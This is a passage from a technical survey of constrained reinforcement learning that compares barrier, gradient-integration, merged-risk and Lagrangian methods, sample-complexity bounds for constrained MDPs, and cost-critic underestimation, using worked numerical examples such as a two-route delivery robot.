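A barrier acts like a penalty whose weight follows a fixed formula. The term above has the same slope as a Lagrangian penalty with λ_i = 1/(t × margin), where the margin is the distance between the cost and its limit. For t = 20, the weight is 0.005 when the margin is 10, 0.05 when it is 1, and 5 when it is 0.01. Each constraint has its own weight, which changes as soon as its cost does.

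The policy stays slightly inside its cost limits, so it gives up some reward. In a small problem solved exactly, the loss with m constraints is at most m/t, or 0.5 for ten constraints with t = 20. A larger t reduces the loss by letting the policy settle closer to the limits. But it also makes the gradients near a limit steeper, as *CSPO* notes, so a small error in a cost estimate matters more.

A barrier method also needs a starting policy that meets every limit. If a cost is above its limit, the barrier term is the logarithm of a negative number, which is undefined, so it provides no gradient to follow. With several constraints, finding a policy that meets all the limits at once may be most of the difficulty. A designer could run CRPO until all the limits are met and then switch to a barrier, but a noisy estimate could still lead to a later update that pushes a cost over its limit.

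### Using all the cost gradients at once

Kim, Lee and Oh (2023), in *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*, keep CPO's kind of update when it has a solution and replace the recovery step when it does not. Their replacement, gradient integration, looks for the smallest change to the policy that repairs every violated constraint and keeps the others within their limits. In the notation used above, it solves this quadratic programme:

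minimise ½ xᵀHx subject to b_i·x + k_i ≤ 0 for every i, where k_i = min( √(2δ b_iᵀH⁻¹b_i), c_i + ω )

The number k_i is the required reduction in cost i, and ω is a small safety buffer. If the resulting step is too long for the trust region, the algorithm shortens it without changing its direction.

The table continues the example with two conflicting costs. It assumes that the gradients stay the same, that steps against a single cost have the full length of 0.1, and that the buffer and CRPO's tolerance are zero. Each cell shows how far each cost exceeds its limit.

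| After update | One cost at a time | Gradient integration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 / 0.050 | 0.050 / 0.050 |
| 1 | −0.050 / 0.140 | 0.027 / 0.027 |
| 2 | 0.040 / 0.040 | 0.005 / 0.005 |
| 3 | −0.060 / 0.130 | 0 / 0 |
| 10 | −0.001 / −0.001 | – |

Gradient integration meets both limits after three updates, while the other method needs ten. The difference would be much smaller if the gradients were at right angles.

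The first term in k_i is the largest reduction in cost i possible within the trust region. Without this cap, a cost far above its limit would dominate the update. Suppose one cost exceeds its limit by 5 and has gradient (1, 0), while another exceeds its limit by 0.05 and has gradient (0, 1). The uncapped programme gives the step (−5, −0.05), which shrinks to (−0.1, −0.001) to fit the trust region, so the second cost barely falls. The cap lowers the required reduction in the first cost from 5 to 0.1, and the step becomes (−0.089, −0.045). Kim and colleagues introduced this truncation to keep constraints with large gradients from dominating the others.

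Kim and colleagues prove that the method meets all the limits after a finite number of updates, if the trust region is small enough and some policy can stay below every limit by more than the buffer. The proof also assumes that each cost is a convex function of the policy's parameters, meaning it is shaped like a bowl, so any point where the gradient is zero must be the lowest point. They call this assumption reasonable because work on multi-task learning often makes it, but that doesn't show that it holds for a walking robot. Costs of neural network policies generally don't have this shape, so training can reach a point where a cost is above its limit and every small change to the policy raises it, even though a safe policy exists elsewhere.

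They tested several constraints together on three simulated legged robots: the four-legged Mini-Cheetah and Laikago and the two-legged Cassie. Each robot had to follow speed and turning commands while staying within limits on its body tilt, the height of its centre of mass and the timing of its footsteps. Averaged over the robots, the next-best method needed 1.93 times as many training steps as their full algorithm, SDAC, to satisfy all three limits. SDAC also had the highest reward and the fewest violations on each robot. A Lagrangian method failed to stay within the limits and had the lowest reward.

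This result can't be attributed to gradient integration alone, because SDAC also has a cost critic that predicts the whole distribution of future costs and, unlike CPO, it reuses old data. A separate test isolated the recovery step by comparing gradient integration with reducing the three costs one at a time, in a fixed order. Gradient integration reached the limits sooner and trained more stably. Reducing the most violated cost each time would have been a harder test. Kim and colleagues also could not prove that their method has a better worst case than the one-at-a-time approach.

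### Several rewards as well as several costs

A delivery robot may have to be both fast and smooth, with no natural threshold for either, while staying within limits on collisions and energy. This is a constrained multi-objective problem. A policy is safe Pareto optimal if no other safe policy is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

Rewards can conflict just as costs can. If the gradient for speed is (3, 0) and the gradient for smoothness is (−1, 1), their sum is (2, 1). A step of length 1 in that direction raises speed by 2.68 but lowers smoothness by 0.45. A step of the same length in the direction (1, 4) raises both by 0.73.

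In *Safe and Balanced*, Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024) look for directions of the second kind. When all the limits are met, their algorithm chooses the step that maximizes the smallest gain across the objectives, and an extra term keeps that step near the weighted average of the gradients. When a limit is broken, the algorithm picks one violated constraint and reduces that cost, as CRPO does, so it resolves conflicts between rewards but not between costs, and repairs violations as inefficiently as CRPO. They prove convergence for problems small enough to represent in a table, and report a better balance of reward and safety than CRPO on simulated robot tasks they built.

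### Merging the costs into one risk

Gradient methods differ in which conflicts they resolve. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, note that Gradient Shaping deals with conflicts between constraints, while CoMOGA deals with conflicts between objectives in constrained multi-objective problems. Their own method, CCPO, merges all the constraints into one number and then addresses the conflict between reward and safety.

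Let v_i be the amount by which a state violates constraint i, or zero if it doesn't. CCPO calculates

h = [ log(1 + Σ exp(θ v_i)) − log(m + 1) ] / θ

and converts h into a value between 0 and 1. The constant θ sets how much the worst violation counts relative to the others. Because h is zero only when every constraint is met, merging does no harm if the aim is to have no violations at all. A critic then predicts how much of this risk lies ahead under the current policy.

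The policy update has to balance only two directions, one that raises reward and one that lowers risk. If they conflict, CCPO removes from each the part that opposes the other, scales the results to equal length and adds them. For example, if the reward direction is (1, 0) and the risk-reducing direction is (−0.6, 0.8), removing the opposing parts leaves (0.64, 0.48) and (0, 0.8). Scaled to length 1, these add up to (0.8, 1.6), a direction that raises reward and lowers risk at the same rate.

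Hao and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients and a small enough step, each such update both increases reward and reduces risk. They also explicitly bound the number of updates needed to bring the risk close to its minimum. This is a useful advance because earlier guarantees of this kind mostly concern averages over a training run. But they assume a deterministic environment, and a learning agent can only estimate its gradients.

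The guarantee also covers only the merged risk, which can fall while an individual constraint gets worse. With θ = 1 and two constraints, violations of 2 and 0 give h = 1.14, and violations of 1 and 1 give h = 0.76. The algorithm would count a change from the first case to the second as an improvement, even though it violates a constraint that was previously met.

In an emergency braking task, CCPO stayed safe from every state tested and came within an average of 1.05% of the best possible result. It also had few violations on four other control tasks.

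### What each added constraint costs to compute

Every method here except CCPO usually needs a separate critic for each cost, but the methods differ more in how many gradients they need.

| Method | Cost gradients per update | Pairs of cost gradients to combine when m = 3, 10 and 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian or barrier | 1, for the weighted sum | none |
| CRPO | 0 or 1 | none |
| CPO | m | 6, 55 and 5,050 |
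| SDAC, with gradient integration | m | 6, 55 and 5,050 |
| CCPO | 1, for the merged risk | none |

The pairs are the distinct entries in the table S, including each gradient paired with itself. Combining two gradients is quick, but CPO must first multiply every gradient by H⁻¹. For a neural network, H is too large to invert, so CPO approximates each product with an iterative method. Ten constraints require 11 of these products per update.

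Kim and colleagues name as a limitation that the computation for gradient integration grows with the square of the number of constraints. With three constraints on Mini-Cheetah, SDAC was the third fastest of four algorithms in actual training time. For problems with many constraints, they suggest using a random subset at each update. This would save time, but each update would again neglect some of the other costs, which gradient integration was meant to prevent.

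So far, the evidence that gradient integration is faster comes from tests with three constraints, and CRPO's experiments used two. These results don't show how the methods behave with ten or more genuinely different costs.

### When the limits contradict one another

All these methods assume that some policy meets every limit. If none exists, better optimisation cannot produce one.

Suppose a delivery robot has a short route with a delay of 1 and a risk of 3, and a long route with a delay of 4 and a risk of 1. The limits are 2 for average delay and 1.5 for average risk. If the robot takes the short route with probability p, its average delay is 4 − 3p and its average risk is 1 + 2p. The delay limit requires p to be at least 0.67 and the risk limit requires it to be at most 0.25, so the robot can meet either limit but not both.

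When no policy can meet all the limits, the algorithms fail in different ways. With accurate estimates and a small tolerance, CRPO never takes a step to improve reward and ends with no candidate policies. In a Lagrangian method, at least one multiplier keeps growing. A barrier method has no feasible policy to start from, and the guarantee for gradient integration no longer applies. But a poor cost critic or stuck training can cause the same symptoms, so they don't prove that the limits are impossible to meet.

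A more direct check is to ignore reward and train a policy to minimise the largest excess over any limit. In the example, the minimum is 0.5, at p = 0.5. The feasibility margin is this minimum with its sign reversed, so here it is −0.5. A linear programme can calculate the margin exactly in a small problem with known probabilities, but in a large problem the check gives only an estimate, because training may miss a better policy.

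The designer then has to relax the limits or rank them.

| Choice | p | Delay (limit 2) | Risk (limit 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relax both limits by the same amount | 0.50 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| Relax both by the same percentage | 0.47 | 2.59 | 1.94 |
| Put risk first, then reduce delay | 0.25 | 3.25 | 1.50 |
| Put delay first, then reduce risk | 0.67 | 2.00 | 2.33 |

Relaxing both limits by the same amount makes sense only if the costs are in comparable units. Relaxing them by the same percentage avoids that problem, but then a 29% increase in risk counts as no worse than a 29% increase in delay. If the risk is to people, ranking the limits is easier to defend. The algorithm first meets the most important limit, then stays within it while reducing the next cost as far as possible, and so on down the list. This may take a separate training run for each limit, and a low-ranked cost can end up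 very high.

An upper bound on the multipliers also relaxes the limits, but less visibly. If a multiplier can't go above 10, the algorithm will allow an extra unit of that cost whenever it brings more than 10 units of reward. Many implementations include such a bound to keep training stable, and a designer who doesn't know that the limits can't all be met may mistake the resulting policy for a safe one. Setting new limits openly, so that others can judge them, is better, as is changing the problem, for example by using a slower robot or adding a third route.

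## How much more data do more states, actions and constraints require?

A linear programme can solve a small CMDP exactly, and extra states and actions enlarge that programme more than extra constraints do. A learning agent also has to estimate the numbers that go into the programme. The amount of data it needs depends mainly on the number of states and actions, how far ahead the agent looks, and how far below the cost limits a policy can stay.

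### A CMDP as a linear programme

A linear programme looks for the highest value of a weighted sum of variables, subject to limits on other weighted sums of the same variables. In a CMDP with finitely many states and actions, the variables are visit frequencies. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with a visit at step t counting as γ^t. If ρ(s) is the probability of starting in state s and P(s'|s, a) is the probability of moving from s to s' after action a, the problem is to

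maximise Σ r(s, a) x(s, a)

subject to Σ_a x(s', a) = ρ(s') + γ Σ P(s'|s, a) x(s, a) for every state s',

Σ c_i(s, a) x(s, a) ≤ d_i for i = 1, …, m, and x(s, a) ≥ 0.

The equations in the second line make the visits to each state equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals. The solution directly gives a policy that, in state s, takes action a with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of x over all actions in s.

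With S states, A actions and m costs, the programme has S × A variables, S equations and m cost limits. For 10,000 states and 10 actions, that is 100,000 variables and 10,000 equations. An extra cost adds one limit, while an extra sensor reading with ten possible values multiplies the number of states by ten, which gives a million variables and 100,000 equations.

The same count explains why the best policy for a CMDP needs so little randomness. The permitted solutions form a polytope, a many-dimensional shape with flat sides, and at least one of its corners is an optimal solution. At a corner, at most S + m variables are above zero. If the agent visits every state, each state has at least one of these variables, which leaves at most m for additional actions, so the agent chooses randomly in at most m states. With five limits and 10,000 states, it always takes the same action in at least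 9,995 of them.

In the two-route example without a cost limit, the only corners are "always fast" and "always slow". Adding the limit removes the "always fast" corner and creates a new one, where the robot takes the fast route one time in three.

### Two standards for a good policy

The programme needs the transition probabilities P, which a learning agent doesn't know. Theorists measure the difficulty of learning by sample complexity, the number of observed transitions that guarantees a good policy with high probability. The simplest setting assumes a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the learner chooses. The learner can then sample transitions from a rare state without finding a way to reach it.

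*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) considers two standards for the final policy. Both allow its expected reward to fall short of the best feasible reward by up to ε. Relaxed feasibility also allows the expected cost to exceed its limit by up to ε, while strict feasibility allows no excess.

The method samples every state-action pair equally often from the simulator and uses the observed frequencies to estimate the transition probabilities. It then runs a Lagrangian method on the estimated problem and returns a mixture of the resulting policies. It loosens the limit slightly for relaxed feasibility, and for strict feasibility it tightens the limit to leave room for estimation errors.

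For one constraint, with constants and logarithms left out, the numbers of samples that suffice are

relaxed: SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

strict: SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ ζ² ε²)

Rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1 at each step, so no discounted total exceeds 1/(1 − γ). As before, ζ is the feasibility margin.

Both bounds have matching lower bounds, so no method can do much better in the worst case. The relaxed bound equals the known lower bound for MDPs without constraints, which also applies to CMDPs because a CMDP whose limit never matters is effectively unconstrained. For strict feasibility, Vaswani and colleagues prove a new lower bound that depends on every quantity in the same way as the upper bound. A constrained problem is therefore about as easy to learn as an unconstrained one if small violations are allowed, but ruling them out can make it much harder.

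### Why a thin margin is expensive

Suppose the limit on expected cost is 2. A robot can make a delivery, with reward 10 and cost 2, or stay at its base, with reward 0 and cost 1. Always delivering meets the limit exactly. If the cost estimates may be off by 0.05, a cautious designer tightens the limit to 1.95. The robot can then deliver at most 95% of the time, and expected reward falls from 10 to 9.5.

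Now suppose staying at the base costs 1.9, so ζ is 0.1 instead of 1. Under the tightened limit, the robot can deliver only half the time, and expected reward falls to 5. To lose no more than 0.5, the designer has to reduce the allowance for errors to 0.005. An estimate that is ten times more accurate takes about 100 times as many samples, which explains the factor 1/ζ².

In general, strict feasibility requires the estimated cost to be accurate to about ε(1 − γ)ζ, while about ε is enough for relaxed feasibility. The strict bound is therefore 1/((1 − γ)²ζ²) times the relaxed one. The two are equal at the largest possible margin, ζ = 1/(1 − γ).

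### A problem with 10,000 states

*Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) extends the method to m constraints, with a multiplier for each. Its relaxed bound is m times the corresponding one-constraint bound, and its strict bound is m³ times the corresponding one.

In a problem with S = 10,000, A = 10, γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and ζ = 10, no discounted total can exceed 100, so the permitted error ε is 1% of that maximum and the margin ζ is 10%.

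| Constraints | Relaxed feasibility | Strict feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹¹ samples | 10¹³ samples |
| 5 | 5 × 10¹¹ samples | 1.25 × 10¹⁵ samples |

Even the smallest of these figures means a million samples for each state-action pair. The total is 10,000 times the 10 million steps for which Ray and colleagues trained the Point robot. Neural network methods need far fewer samples because they generalise between similar states and do not guarantee a good result on the hardest possible problem.

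The next table shows how the bounds grow when one quantity changes and the others keep their values.

| Change from the one-constraint case | Relaxed bound | Strict bound |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many states or actions | × 10 | × 10 |
| γ rises from 0.99 to 0.999 | × 1,000 | × 100,000 |
| ε falls from 1 to 0.5 | × 4 | × 4 |
| ζ falls from 10 to 1 | no change | × 100 |
| Five constraints instead of one | × 5 | × 125 |

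The horizon has such a large effect partly because ε and ζ stay fixed while the largest possible total rises from 100 to 1,000. If ε and ζ also grew tenfold, each bound would increase only tenfold.

The number of states can grow more than the number of actions or constraints. Point has 60 sensor readings, and splitting each into just two levels would give about 10¹⁸ states. The number of actions can also grow rapidly, for example when several agents act together. By comparison, a designer rarely writes more than a few dozen constraints.

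### Does the data really grow as m³?

The factor of 125 for five constraints may come from the proof technique, because Buckley and colleagues give upper bounds, or amounts of data that are enough for their method. The one-constraint lower bound still applies, since a designer could list the same constraint five times. Up to constants and logarithms, the five-constraint problem in the example therefore needs between 10¹³ and 1.25 × 10¹⁵ samples in the worst case.

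Buckley and colleagues themselves suspect that m³ is too high, because a 2022 bound by Bai and colleagues for the same setting grows only in proportion to m:

mSA / ((1 − γ)⁶ ζ² ε²)

This bound grows faster with the horizon. With γ = 0.99 and five constraints, it gives 5 × 10¹⁵ samples, four times the figure from Buckley and colleagues. But with more than ten constraints, this bound is the smaller one, so the data requirement cannot keep growing as m³ beyond that point.

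Part of the growth comes from how the proof handles multipliers. It rounds each one to a grid of values and requires the estimates to be accurate for every combination. With 1,000 values per multiplier, five multipliers have 10¹⁵ combinations. The bound depends only on the logarithm of this number, but Buckley and colleagues explain that a later step squares the logarithmic term, which adds a factor of m².

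Their bound on the reward lost by tightening the limits also grows in proportion to m, but this growth looks avoidable. If the method tightens every limit by Δ, an agent could follow the safest policy with probability Δ/ζ and the best feasible policy the rest of the time. Every cost would then be at least Δ below its original limit. For a given ζ, the largest possible loss of reward therefore does not depend on m.

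Adding costs also requires little extra data, because each transition helps to predict the future total of every cost. Vaswani and colleagues note that if the learner also has to estimate the one-step costs, the number of samples rises only by a factor of log(m + 1).

A 2021 bound by HasanzadeZonuzy, Kalathil and Shakkottai for relaxed feasibility depends on m only through a logarithm, but it grows as S² instead of S. With 10,000 states and five constraints, replacing mS with S² makes the bound 2,000 times larger, before including the logarithm. The replacement would improve the bound only if there were about as many constraints as states. The bound also covers only small errors, with ε below about 0.02 in the example, so it does not apply when ε = 1.

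### Constraints that shrink the margin

Extra constraints can also increase the amount of data needed in another way, because a single policy has to stay ζ below all the limits at once. The delivery robot from the earlier example has two routes, one with a delay of 1 and a risk of 3, and the other with a delay of 4 and a risk of 1. This time the limits are 3 for average delay and 2 for average risk, so the robot can meet both.

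With only the risk limit, the safest policy always takes the long route, and ζ is 1. With both the risk and delay limits, the safest policy takes the short route 40% of the time. Its average delay is 2.8 and its average risk is 1.8, so ζ is 0.2. The factor 1/ζ² therefore grows from 1 to 25, not counting any factor for the number of constraints. Adding a near-copy of the risk limit instead of the delay limit would have left ζ almost unchanged.

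The number of constraints is therefore a poor guide to how much data a problem needs. Ten compatible limits can be easier to learn under than two that are hard to satisfy together. Vaswani and colleagues show that, with one constraint, a learner can estimate ζ to within a factor of two using about SA/((1 − γ)³ζ²) extra samples. That is 10⁹ in the example, far fewer than the main task needs. Buckley and colleagues leave the difficulty of estimating ζ with several constraints for future work.

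### When an easier problem needs less data

All these bounds describe the worst case. *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (Jiang and Ye, 2024) instead uses the structure of the particular problem. It measures difficulty by Δ, the gap between the best corner of the polytope and the others. If the gap is wide, rough estimates are enough to identify the best corner, and the method can then concentrate on calculating the exact probabilities there.

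The amount of data then grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε², so halving the permitted error doubles the data instead of quadrupling it. However, the data requirement grows much faster with the number of states. Without constraints, the bound is about S⁴A/((1 − γ)⁴Δε). In a problem with 10,000 states and γ = 0.99, this is smaller than the ordinary bound only when ε is below about 10⁻¹⁴ times Δ. For large problems, the result mainly shows that the worst case isn't inevitable.

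### Learning without a generative model

A real robot can learn about a state only by reaching it, and only about the actions it takes there. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) shows that this restriction need not worsen the worst-case rate. For episodes of H steps and one constraint, its method needs SAH³/ε² episodes for relaxed feasibility and SAH⁵/(ζ²ε²) for strict feasibility. These bounds match the corresponding lower bounds, with H in place of 1/(1 − γ).

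The method encourages exploration by adding a bonus to the reward of rarely tried actions and subtracting a bonus from their cost. It updates its estimated probabilities only when the number of visits to some state-action pair doubles. Fewer updates make it easier to prove that the estimates are accurate.

In this setting, "strict" describes only the final policy. During training, the robot may exceed its limit while it tries actions whose costs it has underestimated. Liu, Li and Yang leave extensions to several constraints and to function approximation for future work.

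A thin margin also requires more data when a task never ends and the designer limits the long-run average cost. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) proves a lower bound on the number of samples needed for strict feasibility in this setting. The bound again grows as SA/(ζ²ε²), multiplied by a factor that depends on the problem's structure.

### Extra states that need little extra data

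A large number of states can make a problem look harder than it is when the agent already knows how part of the state changes. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) adds a running tally of past violations to the state, much as Sootla and colleagues add the remaining budget. For a run of T steps, the tally can take about 4T^1.5 values, which is about four billion for a million steps.

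The agent computes the tally's next value from a known formula, so it still has to estimate only the original transition probabilities. Both the lost reward and the total violation grow as √T, which is the best possible rate. The average violation per step therefore halves when the run is four times as long. This supports Sootla and colleagues' suggestion that a known update can offset some of the added difficulty of a larger state.

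The number of arithmetic operations grows as S²A T^2.5, so a run ten times as long takes about 316 times as much calculation. Yu, Bae and Lee analyse one constraint, and tracking each of several constraints separately would require much more calculation.

### Replacing the state count with features

In most large problems, the agent has to learn how the state changes, and it can't visit every state even once. It needs some way to apply what it learns in one state to others. A linear CMDP assumes that a known list of d numbers, the feature vector φ(s, a), captures everything relevant about each state-action pair:

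P(s'|s, a) = φ(s, a) · μ(s'), r(s, a) = φ(s, a) · ψ_r, c(s, a) = φ(s, a) · ψ_c

The agent knows the features φ but not μ. Suppose a dispatcher handles a million kinds of job, and the next job is always drawn from a weighted average of 20 fixed probability distributions over jobs. The features are the 20 weights, which depend on the current job and the dispatcher's decision. The dispatcher then has to learn the 20 distributions, which make up μ, instead of a separate one for each combination of job and decision. The expected future reward and cost of any policy are also linear in the same 20 features.

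Liu, Yang and Vaswani (2025), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*, prove that the following numbers of samples are enough for one constraint:

relaxed: d² / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²)

strict: d² / ((1 − γ)⁶ ζ² ε²)

Neither bound contains S or A. The method queries only a core set of roughly d state-action pairs, chosen so that their features cover those of all the others. The relaxed bound is within a factor of 1/(1 − γ) of the lower bound for linear problems without constraints. Liu, Yang and Vaswani conjecture that the strict bound has the right dependence on d, ε and ζ.

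The table compares the relaxed bounds for A = 10, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1.

| Method | 10,000 states | 10 million states |
|---|---|---|
| Separate entry for each state and action | 10¹¹ | 10¹⁴ |
| Linear, d = 20 | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
| Linear, d = 50 | 2.5 × 10¹¹ | 2.5 × 10¹¹ |

With 10,000 states, features lower the bound only if the number of features, d, is below about 32, because the linear bound grows with d² and has an extra factor for the horizon. With 10 million states, features lower the bound by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

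The assumption is strong, though. If a robot moves reliably between 10,000 floor squares, each square is the certain result of some move, and that result can't be expressed as a combination of the others. An exact linear description therefore needs at least 10,000 features, at least as many as there are states. Navigation tasks like those in Safety Gym are closer to this case than to the dispatcher's.

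### Staying within the limit while learning

Linear structure can also help an agent stay safe during training. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for linear CMDPs. With high probability, the policy used in every episode meets the limit on expected cost, though the actual cost of a single episode can still exceed that limit.

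Earlier methods with this guarantee repeatedly solved a linear programme, which is impractical with very many states. Kitamura and colleagues instead search over a single multiplier. They estimate reward optimistically, to encourage exploration, and safety pessimistically. They repeatedly halve the range of possible multipliers, looking for a small one whose policy still passes the pessimistic safety check. The amount of computation does not grow with the number of states.

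At first, the agent knows so little that even a very large multiplier may not give a policy that passes. It then falls back on a policy that the designer already knows to be safe by a margin ξ. The number of episodes that need this fallback grows only with the logarithm of the number of episodes, K. Over all K episodes, the lost reward grows as

√(d⁵ H⁸ K) / ξ

For d = 20, H = 100 and ξ = 10, the agent would need about 3 × 10²⁰ episodes before this bound guaranteed an average loss of at most 1 per episode, which is far too many to be practical. The result is still important because it shows that safe learning doesn't have to become harder as the number of states grows. But it covers only one constraint and requires a safe policy from the start.

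### Learning the features as well

Designers rarely know the right features. Like a linear CMDP, a low-rank CMDP assumes that a short feature vector describes the transitions, but the agent has to learn the features from data. In *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) choose the features that make the observed transitions most likely and then plan with a Lagrange multiplier.

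Their proof assumes that the agent starts with a finite list of candidate descriptions that includes the true one, and that it can sample states as often as its current policy would visit them. It can do this by, for example, restarting the task and following the policy for a random number of steps, but the guarantees don't count violations during these runs. The robot on 10,000 squares remains a problem because learning the features does not reduce how many it needs.

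To find good features, the agent sometimes has to take random actions, which may be unsafe. Zhou and colleagues therefore give separate results for the policies the method recommends and for the policies that include this exploration. For the recommended policies, total lost reward and total violation over K rounds both grow as

A d² √K / (1 − γ)²

This bound, unlike those for linear CMDPs, grows with the number of actions, because the agent has to try them all to learn the features. If exploration rounds are counted, the bound grows with the number of rounds K as K^(3/4) instead of √K, so halving the average violation takes 16 times as many rounds instead of four times as many.

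In these totals, a safe round can offset an unsafe one. Zhou and colleagues also analyse a stricter total that counts only the amounts above the limit. With exploration included, that total grows as K^(7/8) over K rounds, so halving the average excess per round takes 256 times as many rounds. They state that none of these results guarantees safety in each episode during learning. They analyse one constraint and expect the method to extend to several.

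## What breaks when neural networks replace tables?

A table stores a separate prediction for every state, so an algorithm can correct one entry without changing the rest. A neural network uses the same parameters for all states, so correcting one prediction changes others. The main theorem behind Lagrangian methods still holds approximately with a network, but guarantees that the trained policy will meet its cost limits mostly do not. Those guarantees depend on accurate cost predictions, and a learned cost critic tends to make policies look safer than they are.

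### The theorem that survives

For any multipliers, the Lagrangian's maximum over all policies is at least the reward of the best feasible policy. The dual value is the smallest of these upper bounds, and the duality gap is the dual value minus the best feasible reward. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded, some policy meets every limit with room to spare, and policies can assign any probabilities to the actions in each state. The theorem covers any number of constraints and allows continuous states and actions.

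The proof relies on visit frequencies, the variables of the linear programme in the previous section. For any two policies, there is a third whose visit frequencies, reward and costs are all halfway between theirs. As a result, relaxing a limit in equal steps never brings increasing gains in reward, which is enough to rule out a gap.

The two-route example shows why the third condition matters. With cost limits of 1, 2, 3 and 4, a robot that can choose between the routes at random earns at most 6, 7.33, 8.67 and 10. A robot that cannot choose at random earns 6 until the limit reaches 4. At a limit of 2, its dual value is 7.33, so the duality gap is 1.33.

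The theorem is encouraging for large problems because the dual problem has only one unknown per constraint, whether the state is a grid square or a camera image. The dual problem is also convex, so every local minimum is a global one. However, maximizing the Lagrangian for even one set of multipliers is a full reinforcement learning problem.

### Policies that a network can only approximate

Suppose a network can match the action probabilities of any policy to within a total difference of ε in every state. If rewards and costs are totalled and multiplied by 1 − γ, which turns them into weighted averages per step, the network's dual value falls short of the best feasible reward by at most

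(B_r + B_c Σ λ_i) ε / (1 − γ)

Here B_r and B_c are the largest possible reward and cost at one step. The λ_i are the optimal multipliers for a stricter problem where every limit is lowered by B_c ε/(1 − γ). If the feasibility margin is smaller than this amount, no policy can meet the stricter limits and the bound gives no guarantee.

Paternain and colleagues conclude that using a network loses almost nothing, but this holds only if ε is much smaller than 1 − γ. With rewards and costs of at most 1, multipliers that add up to 4 and γ = 0.99, an ε of 0.0001 limits the loss to at most 0.05 per step. An ε of 0.01 raises that limit to 5, which is more than the maximum reward per step.

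The same formula, as stated for ordinary discounted totals, seems to be missing a second factor of 1/(1 − γ). Suppose a robot earns 1 per step until a wrong action disables it permanently, and a perfect policy earns a discounted total of 100. A network that can't reduce the probability of the wrong action below 0.005 earns only 67, although the formula allows a loss of at most 1.

Paternain and colleagues also acknowledge that most policy networks don't satisfy the approximation condition, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. For example, if a robot steers left for the fast route and right for the slow one, with a wall in between, a bell-shaped distribution wide enough to cover both routes also assigns probability to steering into the wall.

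### What the theorem does not promise

Paternain and colleagues prove that a Lagrangian algorithm converges, but they assume that reinforcement learning always finds a policy whose Lagrangian value is within some δ of the highest. Gradient training may not find such a policy, because it can stop at a local maximum, and the theorem doesn't limit how far that may be below the global maximum.

Their algorithm also completes this training before every multiplier update. With a starting multiplier of 0, a best multiplier of 4/3, and a step size and tolerance of 0.1 each, the proof allows up to 89 updates, each with its own training run. They note that this may take too much computation, and practical algorithms usually update the policy and the multipliers together.

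The theorem concerns the dual value, a single number, so it also doesn't guarantee that each intermediate policy is safe. As the two-route example showed, a policy that maximises the Lagrangian at the best multiplier can still break the limit.

In a small test, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When an exact shortest-path algorithm maximised the Lagrangian, the duality gap effectively vanished. With a single gradient step per update, it shrank more slowly. Paternain and colleagues also made the policy coarser by forcing groups of neighbouring squares to share action probabilities. The gap grew with group size, and with the largest groups the agent could not learn the task.

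### How a critic's error becomes a violation

The zero-gap theorem treats expected costs as known, but a learning agent estimates them with a cost critic. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) explains why even a critic whose errors average zero leads to constraint violations.

Suppose the cost limit is 25 and an agent has ten possible actions, each with a true expected future cost of 27. The critic's errors are independent, and each prediction is equally likely to be 5 too high or 5 too low. The predictions are right on average, but there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of them is 22. An agent trained to reduce predicted cost will choose an action predicted at 22, which appears to meet the limit even though its true expected cost is 27.

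The error also spreads because a critic usually learns to predict the current cost plus γ times its own prediction for the next step. An underestimate at one state therefore lowers the predictions for the states that lead to it. If each update is too low by 0.05 and γ is 0.99, the prediction ends up too low by 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5.

A constant error in a critic's predictions does less harm when the critic predicts reward than when it predicts cost. Adding 10 to every predicted reward does not change which action looks best, but subtracting 10 from every predicted cost makes a policy with a cost of 30 appear to meet a limit of 25. If the algorithm also uses the critic to update the multiplier, the penalty will fall when it should rise. Some algorithms, such as the one by Stooke and colleagues, avoid this by using the measured cost of recent episodes instead. This corrects a constant error,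 but it can't fix a critic that makes one dangerous turn look safer than the alternatives.

The problem is worse for off-policy methods, which reuse data from earlier policies so that they need fewer new steps. Their critics have to predict the current policy's cost from what other policies did. Wu and colleagues tested a Lagrangian version of SAC by comparing its critic's cost predictions with the average discounted cost over 100 test episodes. The critic severely underestimated cost, and the policy often exceeded the cost limit.

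On-policy methods, which use only fresh data, have the same bias. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared the cost estimates of CPO and the PID Lagrangian method with the average cost of 1,000 episodes. Both methods consistently underestimated cost during training in several environments.

### Rare costs and unfamiliar states

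When costs are rare, a critic has few examples of them to learn from. If a collision occurs once in 10,000 steps, a random batch of 256 stored steps contains one only about 2.5% of the time. A critic that always predicts zero cost for the next step would be right 99.99% of the time. As the policy becomes safer, the critic gets even fewer examples of collisions.

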